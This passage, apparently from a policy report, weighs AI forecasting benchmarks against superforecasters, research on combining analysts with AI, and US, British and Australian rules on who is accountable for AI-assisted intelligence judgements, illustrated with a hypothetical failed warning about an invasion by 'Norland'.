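| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance, but scores varied so much between questions that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The four best individual forecasters were all human. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so pooling more machine forecasts does not make up for failing to choose good ones.

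In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions drawn from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

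Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. ForecastBench compares today's AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. They worked mostly alone and updated little, although they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for comparing AI with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cited the large margin by which professionals had been winning on Metaculus, but that margin had nearly disappeared by the September report, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

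Bots are sometimes overconfident, whereas the Canadian analysts were too cautious. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a standard statistical correction to bots' forecasts from early 2025 improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, so the raw probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. Developers also report that some bots mistook open questions for settled ones and submitted near-certain answers. Many successful bots now cap their probabilities to limit the damage from such errors. A forecaster who works with an AI company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the programs are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. An agency that moves its analysts' cautious probabilities closer to 0 or 100% could make its software's forecasts worse by adjusting them the same way.

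Lower Brier scores are better, but the Canadian analysts' 0.074 cannot be meaningfully compared with the 0.081 that superforecasters recorded on ForecastBench, because the questions differ and anyone can score well on easy ones. No public test appears to have given intelligence analysts and current AI the same questions with the same classified reports.

### How public questions differ from classified ones

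Public questions often come with a market price that already suggests an answer, and ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for its market questions. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, were almost perfectly correlated with the prices it saw (0.994 out of a maximum of 1). *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 entrants did worse than the market price and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters did not reliably beat it either, although they and Cassi's system came closest.

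*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) is less favorable to AI. It reports that leading models added almost nothing to the information already in the price, and that two years of larger models had not changed this. Superforecasters added far more. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and rests on a single round of human forecasts, so it is suggestive at best.

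Copying would matter in intelligence for the same reason as the colonel's repeated story. If a tool gives a probability of 20 per cent because it copied a market, an analyst who consults both may believe she has two independent estimates when she has only one. Traders may bet on whether Norland will invade, but many secret questions, such as whether its general staff has signed an order, have no market price to copy.

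Tournament questions also have clear wording and quick answers. The Metaculus Cup runs for about four months and includes questions on topics such as the price of oil. The evidence for such questions is mostly public, and few people have a reason to falsify it to mislead forecasters. Some tournament questions about wars will have involved deception, but the organisers did not design these contests to measure how well entrants resist it. For a question about Norland, the best evidence may be one secret report of uncertain origin, and the opposing government is trying to mislead the forecaster.

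AI is also weaker at conditional questions, which policymakers ask constantly. The adviser will want to know, for example, what Norland would do if Washington moved a carrier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best humans. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what caused what. If Norland tends to attack when carriers are nearby, the carriers may have provoked it, or Washington may have sent them because it saw an attack coming.

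### Where AI may soon do better than analysts

The case for AI is still strong on the questions it has been tested on. The bot team went from losing heavily in mid-2025 to near parity a year later. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, so an agency may not need a specialised system to get this performance. Governments have already started to buy such forecasts. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, mentions that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

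AI's speed strengthens the case for using it when time is short. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A forecaster writing in Telling the Future says AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One program read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. The forecaster once thought AI's lack of human judgement would hold it back, but he now suspects that people often use judgement as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and that AI doesn't need the shortcut.

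This suggests that the Norland desk could use AI for many small forecasts that no analyst has time to make. Will Norland's railway cancel passenger trains this week? Will its central bank raise interest rates before the exercise ends? How often, in the past fifty years, has a force this size massed on a border and then withdrawn without attacking? A good system may already match a busy analyst on these short-range questions, where the evidence is mostly public and the outcome will be clear. An agency would be foolish to wait until AI can reliably detect deception before using it for such forecasts.

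The cup lasts only four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over years, and a forecaster at Mantic still thinks people are better at those. The cup also can't test explanations of past events, which have no outcome to score. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year, perhaps because they start from historical rates. A surprise attack also departs from historical rates, so a system that predicts armies on a border will go home, because they usually do, will be right most of the time but miss the attack.

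### Combining an analyst with AI

If people and machines have different strengths, they may do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed performance differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread, so that they could combine results from tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease.

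| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

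AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss. Creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, showed a gain, but it rests on only 34 results and could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Choosing between "exercise", "invasion" and "bluff" is a decision task, while writing the two pages that explain the choice is closer to a creation task. Although a well-written page can still be wrong, the experiments are therefore more encouraging for joint drafting than for joint judging.

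One set of experiments shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI than people who are bad at it. A veteran of the Norland desk may therefore do better with a good tool than either would alone, while a newcomer may improve with the tool but still do worse than the tool would alone.

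Later work qualifies these findings but does not overturn them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss was no longer clear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that better systems were removing it. Newer evidence makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI and an almost entirely different set of studies. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone, which the second comparison requires.

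The design of the experiments may explain part of the loss. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the original analysis and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, human–AI combinations scored 0.31 below the better partner alone. When they had both, combinations scored 0.30 above, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so some other difference between them could explain the result. If feedback is the cause, the gain would be hard to achieve in judgements of intent, because analysts seldom learn whether those were right.

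Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" can also mislead an agency that does not know which one is better. Suppose an analyst would be right 70 per cent of the time, a model 85 per cent and the two together 80 per cent. Using the model alone is best, but an agency that cannot tell which is better and picks one at random will average 77.5 per cent, so it would do better to combine them. An agency can find out which is better at counting aircraft, but it mostly cannot find out which is better at judging Norland's intentions.

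The most promising arrangement gives people and machines different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that did this by design. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons, though the link may not be causal. On the Norland desk, software could forecast the railway timetable and calculate how often such build-ups end in war, while the analyst decides how much to trust the colonel.

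The analyst and the model can also judge the main question separately. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when people and AI reach their answers independently and a formula combines them. If the analyst puts the chance of invasion at 40 per cent and the model puts it at 20, the average is 30. Whatever Norland does, the Brier score of that average cannot be worse than the average of their two Brier scores. The benefit is largest when the analyst and the model make different mistakes.

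## Who is accountable for a judgement that AI helped to make

If an analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 40 per cent, a model puts it at 20 and the agency reports 30, the published figure is neither the analyst's estimate nor the model's. Even so, under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US directive known as ICD 505, intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from using AI. The directive does not specify whether this means the analyst who signed the paper, the editor who approved it or the official who chose the software.

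### What ICD 505 requires

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect orders that President Trump issued on his first day, mainly about diversity programmes. The section on people, "Centricity of IC Personnel" (IC stands for intelligence community), remains.

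This section makes staff responsible and requires them to understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace the system's findings "when appropriate". Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevents it. The NGA's label is one way to tell them.

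The right to reject a finding means little without time to examine it, and ICD 505 sets no minimum time for review. An agency could give the Norland analyst a "reject" button and ten minutes, or have her approve any number of drafts in a day, and still comply. A separate clause calls for agencies, "when relevant", to design AI so that staff can follow the analytic and sourcing standards. That implies some access to the underlying reports, but a busy office can easily overlook a requirement that isn't stated outright.

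ODNI does not define "substantially influenced" either. If software ranks the report on Norland's blood supplies so low that nobody opens it, AI has changed the judgement. But the agency could reasonably decide that the paper needs no watermark because the analyst wrote it herself.

Most of ICD 505, including its rule on responsibility, does not apply to free public AI that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about Norland's railways is therefore largely outside the directive, but she still has to meet the analytic standards in whatever she writes.

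### Audits, the register and waivers

ICD 505 also requires each agency's chief AI officer to oversee its AI systems until the agency stops using them. The agency must work through that officer to set up a process for identifying who is accountable when AI produces inaccurate or unexpected results.

Agencies must audit their AI "periodically", at intervals they choose, and their staff must be able to verify the results. Agencies must also enter each model in a central register that other agencies can search, with some exceptions for secrecy. An investigator could use the register to find out which model the Norland desk used. Pfaff's proposal for logs matters because the register would not show what the analyst asked or which reports the model left out. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep outputs traceable to inputs only "to the maximum extent practicable".

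An agency may waive the minimum practices for managing AI risk. It must report each waiver within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. Oversight officials can therefore learn of a waiver after it has taken effect. The directive does not require an agency to tell the analysts who use the tool, so the Norland analyst could sign a paper without knowing that her agency had skipped a test of the software that drafted it.

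### What changed on 5 June 2026

The minimum practices in ICD 505 come from National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, and from a framework published with it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

ICD 505 cites other legal foundations, namely the National Security Act, an executive order on intelligence and a 2022 statute. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* summarises that statute as a duty to keep AI policies up to date, including rules on documentation and audits. The most natural reading is that "associated guidance" means the 2024 framework and that ICD 505 remains in force with gaps.

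| Provision of ICD 505 | Where its content comes from | Position after 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff remain responsible and can reject findings | ICD 505 itself | Intact |
| Notice to recipients | ICD 505 itself | Intact |
| Audits and the model register | ICD 505 itself | Intact |
| Impact assessments | NSM-25, the framework and ODNI privacy guidance | Partly refers to rescinded text |
| Minimum risk practices, and waivers from them | NSM-25 and the framework, plus any ODNI additions | Mostly refers to rescinded text |

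The 2024 framework prohibited agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers that it was. That prohibition has been lost. The notice rule in ICD 505 provides much of the same protection, but it has exceptions for security and operations.

NSPM-11's paragraph on accountability forbids agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy. "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" are responsible for meeting "these obligations". The director of the CIA, for example, would be accountable under this paragraph if the agency used AI to spy unlawfully on Americans. The paragraph does not make anyone accountable for a wrong judgement about Norland. A different paragraph requires AI to be reliable and robust, and orders testing.

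Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes a favourable view of the memorandum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He writes that it places accountability with the commanders and agency leaders who already have authority, and he wants Congress to write its main safeguards into law. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to rights. Both mainly discuss surveillance and control of the technology. The memorandum does not specify how much time an analyst should get to check a draft.

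NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, after which agencies must update their own rules. No revision of ICD 505, ICD 203 or the sourcing directive, ICD 206, appears to have been published since NSPM-11. In July 2026 ODNI's *Policies* still listed all three, under a notice that intelligence policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". That notice also appears on ODNI's archived website, so it may predate NSPM-11. The official page *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the latest approval of the standards in ICD 203. Another official page, *AI Ethics*, still listed the 2024 framework a month after the president rescinded the memorandum behind it.

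### Sourcing rules and the citation of AI

Reviewers can hold an analyst to account for a judgement only if they can see what it is based on. ODNI's 2015 directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires analysts to add an endnote whenever a judgement, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on a source. They should cite the most original usable version, which for the Norland colonel's remark is the diplomat's cable rather than the allied summary. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, including which of them meaningfully corroborate one another.

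In a crisis, an agency may publish a paper without full sourcing if it reissues the paper with its sources within 30 days. This is reasonable for a human author, who has read the reports before writing. It is riskier when software has written the draft, because the analyst may not read the reports until it is time to check the citations. An adviser could then act on the paper weeks before anyone reads its sources.

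ICD 206 also allows analysts to list background material separately from their main sources, but not merely to show how widely they searched. The 25 Norland reports that the tool retrieved but never cited therefore have no obvious place in the paper, so the agency has to keep a list of them elsewhere.

ODNI's Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, dated December 2024, sets rules for citing public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting, and it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Pangea Research explains in a guide for open-source researchers that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. A citation should give enough detail, such as the model, its settings and the prompt, for a reader to judge the tool's contribution. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* adds measures of performance and the origin of the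 training data to the list. Babel Street, a software company, gives a sample citation that includes a whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

Some of these details will be hard to supply, because the company behind a commercial model may not disclose its training data, and nobody may have measured how often the model errs on the task. An honest analyst would then have to state in the citation that they do not know.

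The standard also leaves a large gap because it deals with open-source information. If one of the CIA's planned AI co-workers summarises secret cables, the standard does not clearly require the analyst to cite the tool, even though outsiders would find errors hardest to catch in that secret material. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, called the standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

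### British and Australian rules

Britain and Australia do not appear to have published anything as specific as ICD 505 for their intelligence analysts. The nearest British law is Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. As originally passed, it bars these agencies from relying solely on automated processing of personal data to make a decision that significantly affects a person, unless the law authorises the decision or another exception applies. This rule could cover a decision to stop a named traveller, but it would not cover an assessment of Norland's army. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages", but it is general guidance for officials.

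British practice also spreads responsibility for major assessments. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of agency heads and senior officials, agrees its assessments collectively. When Lord Butler presented his 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, he blamed no individual and described a collective operation. Sharing responsibility protects junior analysts from becoming scapegoats, but it can also leave nobody with a personal reason to check the original source.

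Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2024) requires agencies to name officials accountable for carrying it out. It exempts the national intelligence community, but members of that community may adopt parts of it voluntarily. Australia has stronger arrangements for investigating afterwards, since its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can compel witnesses to testify and agencies to hand over documents. On the public record, American analysts have the most explicit personal duty, though classified British and Australian rules may be equally explicit.

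### The case against relying on a signature

Making a person responsible for a system can make the system look safer than it is. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow wrong advice and override right advice. He also argues that the policies help agencies adopt flawed systems, because officials can point to the person who has the final say. When a system fails, officials and suppliers can shift the blame to that person.

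Suppose a congressional committee asks the CIA whether its drafting tool is reliable, and the agency replies that an analyst signs every paper. The reply is true, but the committee still doesn't know how often the tool is wrong or how many of its errors analysts catch. If the agency couldn't point to the analyst's signature, it might have had to produce those figures.

Green would make institutions responsible for justifying their use of algorithms. Before adopting one, an agency would have to show that it suits the task and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. An intelligence agency could provide this evidence by testing whether analysts catch planted errors. Because it could not open a secret system to the public, cleared legislators or an inspector general would have to review it instead. They would need the test results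 as well as a description of the procedure.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it when the system fails. The blame falls on the person nearest to the accident, who may have had little control.

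One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed operators that the system had ordered a relief valve to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve had stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the blame fell on them. An AI draft can mislead the person who signs it in a similar way, because a working citation shows that the tool found one report but not whether it missed others.

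ICD 505 could produce the same result, because the analyst answers for outcomes while other people choose the model, grant waivers and set the deadline. The directive's process for identifying who is accountable could correct this if agencies also use it to examine those people's decisions.

Removing the signature would not solve either problem. Without it, nobody would have a clear duty to read the sources, and people who check sourced facts usually correct far more errors than they introduce. Green's and Elish's arguments are strongest against an agency that offers the signature as its only evidence of safety.

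### Whether accountability changes behaviour

Supporters of named responsibility reply that it makes people more careful before anything goes wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions, while other instruments showed the correct information. The researchers held different groups accountable for overall performance, decision accuracy, response speed or performance on a separate tracking task. A comparison group was not accountable for anything.

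Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not bring the same benefit. An agency that judges its analysts by how quickly they publish should therefore not expect them to check AI more carefully just because their names are on the papers.

The experiment tested accountability under favourable conditions. The students had reliable instruments and could check the aid in seconds, so feeling accountable gave them a reason to do so. The Norland analyst may be unable to see where an allied service got its story, however responsible she feels. The effect may also be weaker among professionals. In the earlier study, the pilots who checked automation more already felt accountable, and telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference.

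Fear of personal blame can also distort judgements. An analyst who expects to lose her job over a missed invasion may call every border exercise a "roughly even chance" of war, although under ODNI's standards analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. She may also follow the tool when she doubts it, because agreeing with the software is easier to defend. Asking her to explain how she reached the judgement, including which sources she opened and which alternatives she rejected, reduces both temptations.

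### What real accountability needs

It is fair to hold a person accountable for a mistaken judgement if she had enough time and access to the sources to find the error, and the authority to stop the paper. Reviewers must also be able to establish afterwards whether she could have caught the error and stopped the paper, which requires a record of the AI's contribution and a process for examining failures.

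An analyst can be accountable for a paper only if she can refuse to sign it. ICD 505 lets her reject the AI's finding, but that is different from holding back a paper that an adviser wants the same day. An agency could let her publish a shorter paper or mark the draft as unreviewed. If a manager overrules her, he should sign in her place. ODNI also requires every agency to name someone who will respond to analysts' concerns about standards, and ODNI's ombudsman can hear complaints confidentially. Those procedures may help her later, but they are too slow for a same-day deadline.

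An agency can calculate how much time a signature requires. Suppose an editor works for 480 minutes a day and each paper has 8 crucial claims that take 3 minutes each to check. Each paper then needs 24 minutes, so the most she can answer for is

480 / (8 × 3) = 20 papers a day

If the software sends an editor 60 papers, she can properly check 20 of them. The agency then has to add editors, publish fewer papers or record that nobody reviewed the other 40.

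Access means she can open the reports behind the crucial claims and find out which databases the tool searched. If a report is too sensitive for her to see, someone with access should check the claim and sign for that part.

The record should include the logs of prompts and searches, the model's version, and the first draft, for comparison with the published paper. This record can protect the analyst as well as expose her, since it can prove that a missing report never reached her screen. Managers could undo this benefit by using the same logs to rank analysts by speed.

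The United States already has a suitable procedure for review after a failure. Under ODNI's *Accountability Reviews* (2011), the Director of National Intelligence can convene a board with access to all relevant records and drafts, whatever their classification, unless a law or court order prevents it. The people under review can give the board written evidence and respond to its findings. However, the director alone decides whether to hold a review, and the procedure is meant for extraordinary failures by agencies or senior staff. The Federation of American Scientists' undated article *Intelligence Accountability Reviews* reported that no director had yet used the power.

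Ordinary failures need a smaller review. ICD 203 already requires agencies to evaluate a selection of their papers regularly, and they could include AI-assisted papers whose judgements turned out right. If reviewers read only the papers that turned out wrong, they will find careless work and may not realise that the work behind the successful papers was just as careless.

### A failed warning

Suppose Norland invades on Friday. The paper the adviser received on Wednesday called an invasion "very unlikely", and the agency's internal estimate was 10 per cent.

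A month earlier, an official had waived a test of the drafting tool's new version on Norland-language reports. On Tuesday the tool missed Sunday's intercept about trains for reservist engineers. Its draft also cited the colonel's reassuring remark from both the embassy cable and the allied summary, as if two sources had confirmed it. The analyst had 30 minutes to check the draft. She confirmed that every crucial claim appeared in the cited reports, then asked for an hour to find out where the allied service had got its story. Her manager refused because the meeting was about to start. She signed, and the paper did not mention that she had been unable to trace the source of the allied summary.

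We can estimate the effect of each fault. As before, the analyst starts at even odds, and each independent reassuring report triples the odds of a withdrawal relative to an invasion. Suppose also that the agency would be four times as likely to intercept such a call if Norland were about to invade.

| What the agency got right | Probability of invasion | ODNI's term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the sources nor the search | 10% | Very unlikely |
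| Traced the colonel's remark | 25% | Unlikely |
| Found the intercept | 31% | Unlikely |
| Both | 57% | Likely |

If only one fault had been corrected, the adviser would still have received a judgement of "unlikely". An inquiry that examined only why the analyst believed the colonel would therefore explain just part of the failure.

The official who granted the waiver should answer for skipping a test that might have revealed the search fault, since the analyst knew nothing about it. The manager should answer for refusing the hour. The analyst should answer for failing to say that she had not traced the allied report. She knew this, and one sentence about it might have led the adviser to question the judgement.

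If the log instead showed the intercept among the reports the tool retrieved but did not cite, and she had kept that list open for two hours, she would be responsible for not reading it. Without a log, reviewers could not tell the two cases apart and would probably blame her in both.

Reviewers should also separate a poor judgement from an unlucky one. Even if the evidence had supported a 25 per cent chance of invasion, Norland would still invade in one such case in four. The paper was faulty because its figure was far from what the evidence supported, which the invasion alone could not prove.

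If the agency later finds that Norland ordered the colonel to lie, it may have to inform Congress. An older version of ODNI's *ICD 112* treats it as a significant intelligence failure when an intelligence product is found to have resulted from foreign deception. The agency should also repeat the searches for every paper that the same version of the tool helped draft, because the analysts who signed those papers do not know what the tool missed.

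## What policymakers need from analysts when AI can answer them directly

After the failed warning on Norland, investigators could at least ask who had signed the paper. If the national security adviser had instead typed her question into a chatbot on Monday morning, she could have had an answer within a minute, but no one would have reviewed or signed it. Whether that would have served her worse depends on what she needed to know and whether she could tell a sound answer from a weak one.

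### What senior British officials asked about AI

The best public evidence on how senior readers react to AI in intelligence comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed assessments about election security. These supposedly rested on the output of a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) that the researchers had invented.

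The officials questioned the AI-based findings much harder than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uneasy about a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm its results. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but would not have taken high-stakes action without other evidence.

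Technical detail reassured a minority of officials, who wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed before. They led the discussion, and colleagues with less technical knowledge dropped out of parts of it. One of those colleagues had not felt confident enough to decide, and said afterwards, "I know so little about AI". Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a main text that anyone can follow, a technical annex for those who ask, and short optional briefings by experts just before important meetings.

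They also propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. This would save busy readers time, but it could hide the figure they most need. Suppose a classifier looks for foreign-run accounts before an election and correctly identifies 95 per cent of both foreign-run and genuine accounts. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are foreign-run, it will flag 95 of them along with 495 genuine ones. A minister about to accuse another country needs to know that only 16 per cent of the flagged accounts are foreign-run, even though the tool is "95 per cent accurate".

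The exercise used one scenario and a small group who knew researchers were watching. It is good evidence of what officials ask for but weaker evidence of what would help them decide well, because the researchers did not test whether officials who got more technical detail made better decisions than those who got less.

### What Britain has done since

Hughes and colleagues found that the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems. They recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI used in intelligence, covering robustness, security, transparency and bias. Each organisation would then approve a system for a particular problem. They also wanted training for analysts, basic briefings for decision-makers, and guidance on when to mention that AI was used and how to describe its uncertainty.

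The heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote a warm foreword. In the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, published the same month, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden promised to "carefully consider" the findings.

Later publications have covered the recommendations only in part. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains to customers how to read statements of likelihood and confidence but does not mention AI. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) includes rules on assurance, meaning the testing and evidence that justify trust in a system, but it applies to defence as a whole. Knack, Shute and Ashurst's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (January 2026) reported that several factors still limited the supply of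 and demand for assurance services. Training also seems unfinished, as Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (June 2026), an essay without peer review, was still making "the pressing case" for it. The agencies may have done more in secret, but no accreditation programme for intelligence AI appears to be public.

### How readers respond to labels and uncertainty

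Most participants in the CETaS research thought a finished paper usually needed to say only that AI had been used, because the analyst should already have allowed for its limits. One interviewee worried that a fuller description might lead readers to give the tool too much weight and discard other sources. The officials in the exercise, however, trusted the AI less. A label can therefore raise or lower readers' trust. The wording also seems to matter, since the West Point cadets followed advice more often when researchers described its source as thoroughly tested.

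AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, argues in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* that a label is not a safeguard if all a reader is supposed to do with it is "be aware". The Norland paper could carry a more useful label: "Software chose the 60 reports behind this paper from 900. Nobody has read the rest." The adviser could then ask someone to read a sample of the other 840 before she relied on the paper.

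Statements of uncertainty can also change meaning before they reach a reader. British analysts call a probability of about 40 to 50 per cent a "realistic possibility", while on ODNI's scale 42 per cent is "unlikely". If a chatbot summarises a British paper for an American official and replaces "realistic possibility" with "unlikely", the same probability will sound less alarming. The UK government says its analysts use words because a figure such as 55 per cent can look more precise than the evidence allows. An official who asks a chatbot for a percentage will probably get one anyway, and may quote it in a meeting as the analysts' own.

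*Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an essay in The Cipher Brief, warns that very good graphics can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, and recommends that designers show uncertainty in maps and dashboards. In an interview with The Foreign Service Journal (2026), an expert said that AI's authoritative tone may similarly lead diplomats to think they have more accurate information than they do.

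### Why customers want answers sooner

*Sustaining Decision Advantage* argues that relevance and timeliness are part of an assessment's quality, because even an excellent paper cannot help an adviser if it arrives the day after the meeting. It notes that Sherman Kent judged analysis by its usefulness to the person deciding, whereas ICD 203 lists relevance fifth among its nine tradecraft standards. The order need not reflect priority, but the essay warns that some analysts may read it that way.

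Policymakers can increasingly get analysis from outside the intelligence agencies. According to the same essay, dozens of defence technology companies are testing AI analysis in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and the agencies supply a shrinking share of what decision-makers read. One company, Rhombus Power, told Fortune in 2024 that it alerted governments to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. That is the company's own account, and a buyer would also need to know how many of its alerts were false.

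Policymakers may turn to AI as much out of frustration with intelligence agencies as for speed. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told a University of Virginia conference that many leaders have been sceptical since the intelligence failure in Iraq. She said that when agencies will not show how they reached a conclusion, officials may turn to their own language models as trusted advisers (NSDPI, *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*, 2026).

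Some politicians already consult chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit he often used them for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his official capacity. Press reports say US President Trump spent hours with xAI's chatbot Grok in December 2025 and asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his downfall. American forces seized Maduro weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

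Faster drafting will do little to win these customers back. *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, also in The Cipher Brief, notes that an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies, source checks and approval. Suppose the Norland paper takes 4 hours to write and 20 to coordinate and approve. If AI cut the writing time to zero, the adviser would get the paper 4 hours sooner. Halving the time for coordination and approval would save 10 hours.

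The essay gives no timings, so nobody outside the agencies can say how typical these proportions are. Some of the 20 hours is useful, because coordination brings out dissents such as the State Department's in 2002. An agency could safely cut the time a draft spends waiting in inboxes, for example by giving reviewers the main sources while the analyst is still writing.

### A fact, a warning and a judgement of intent

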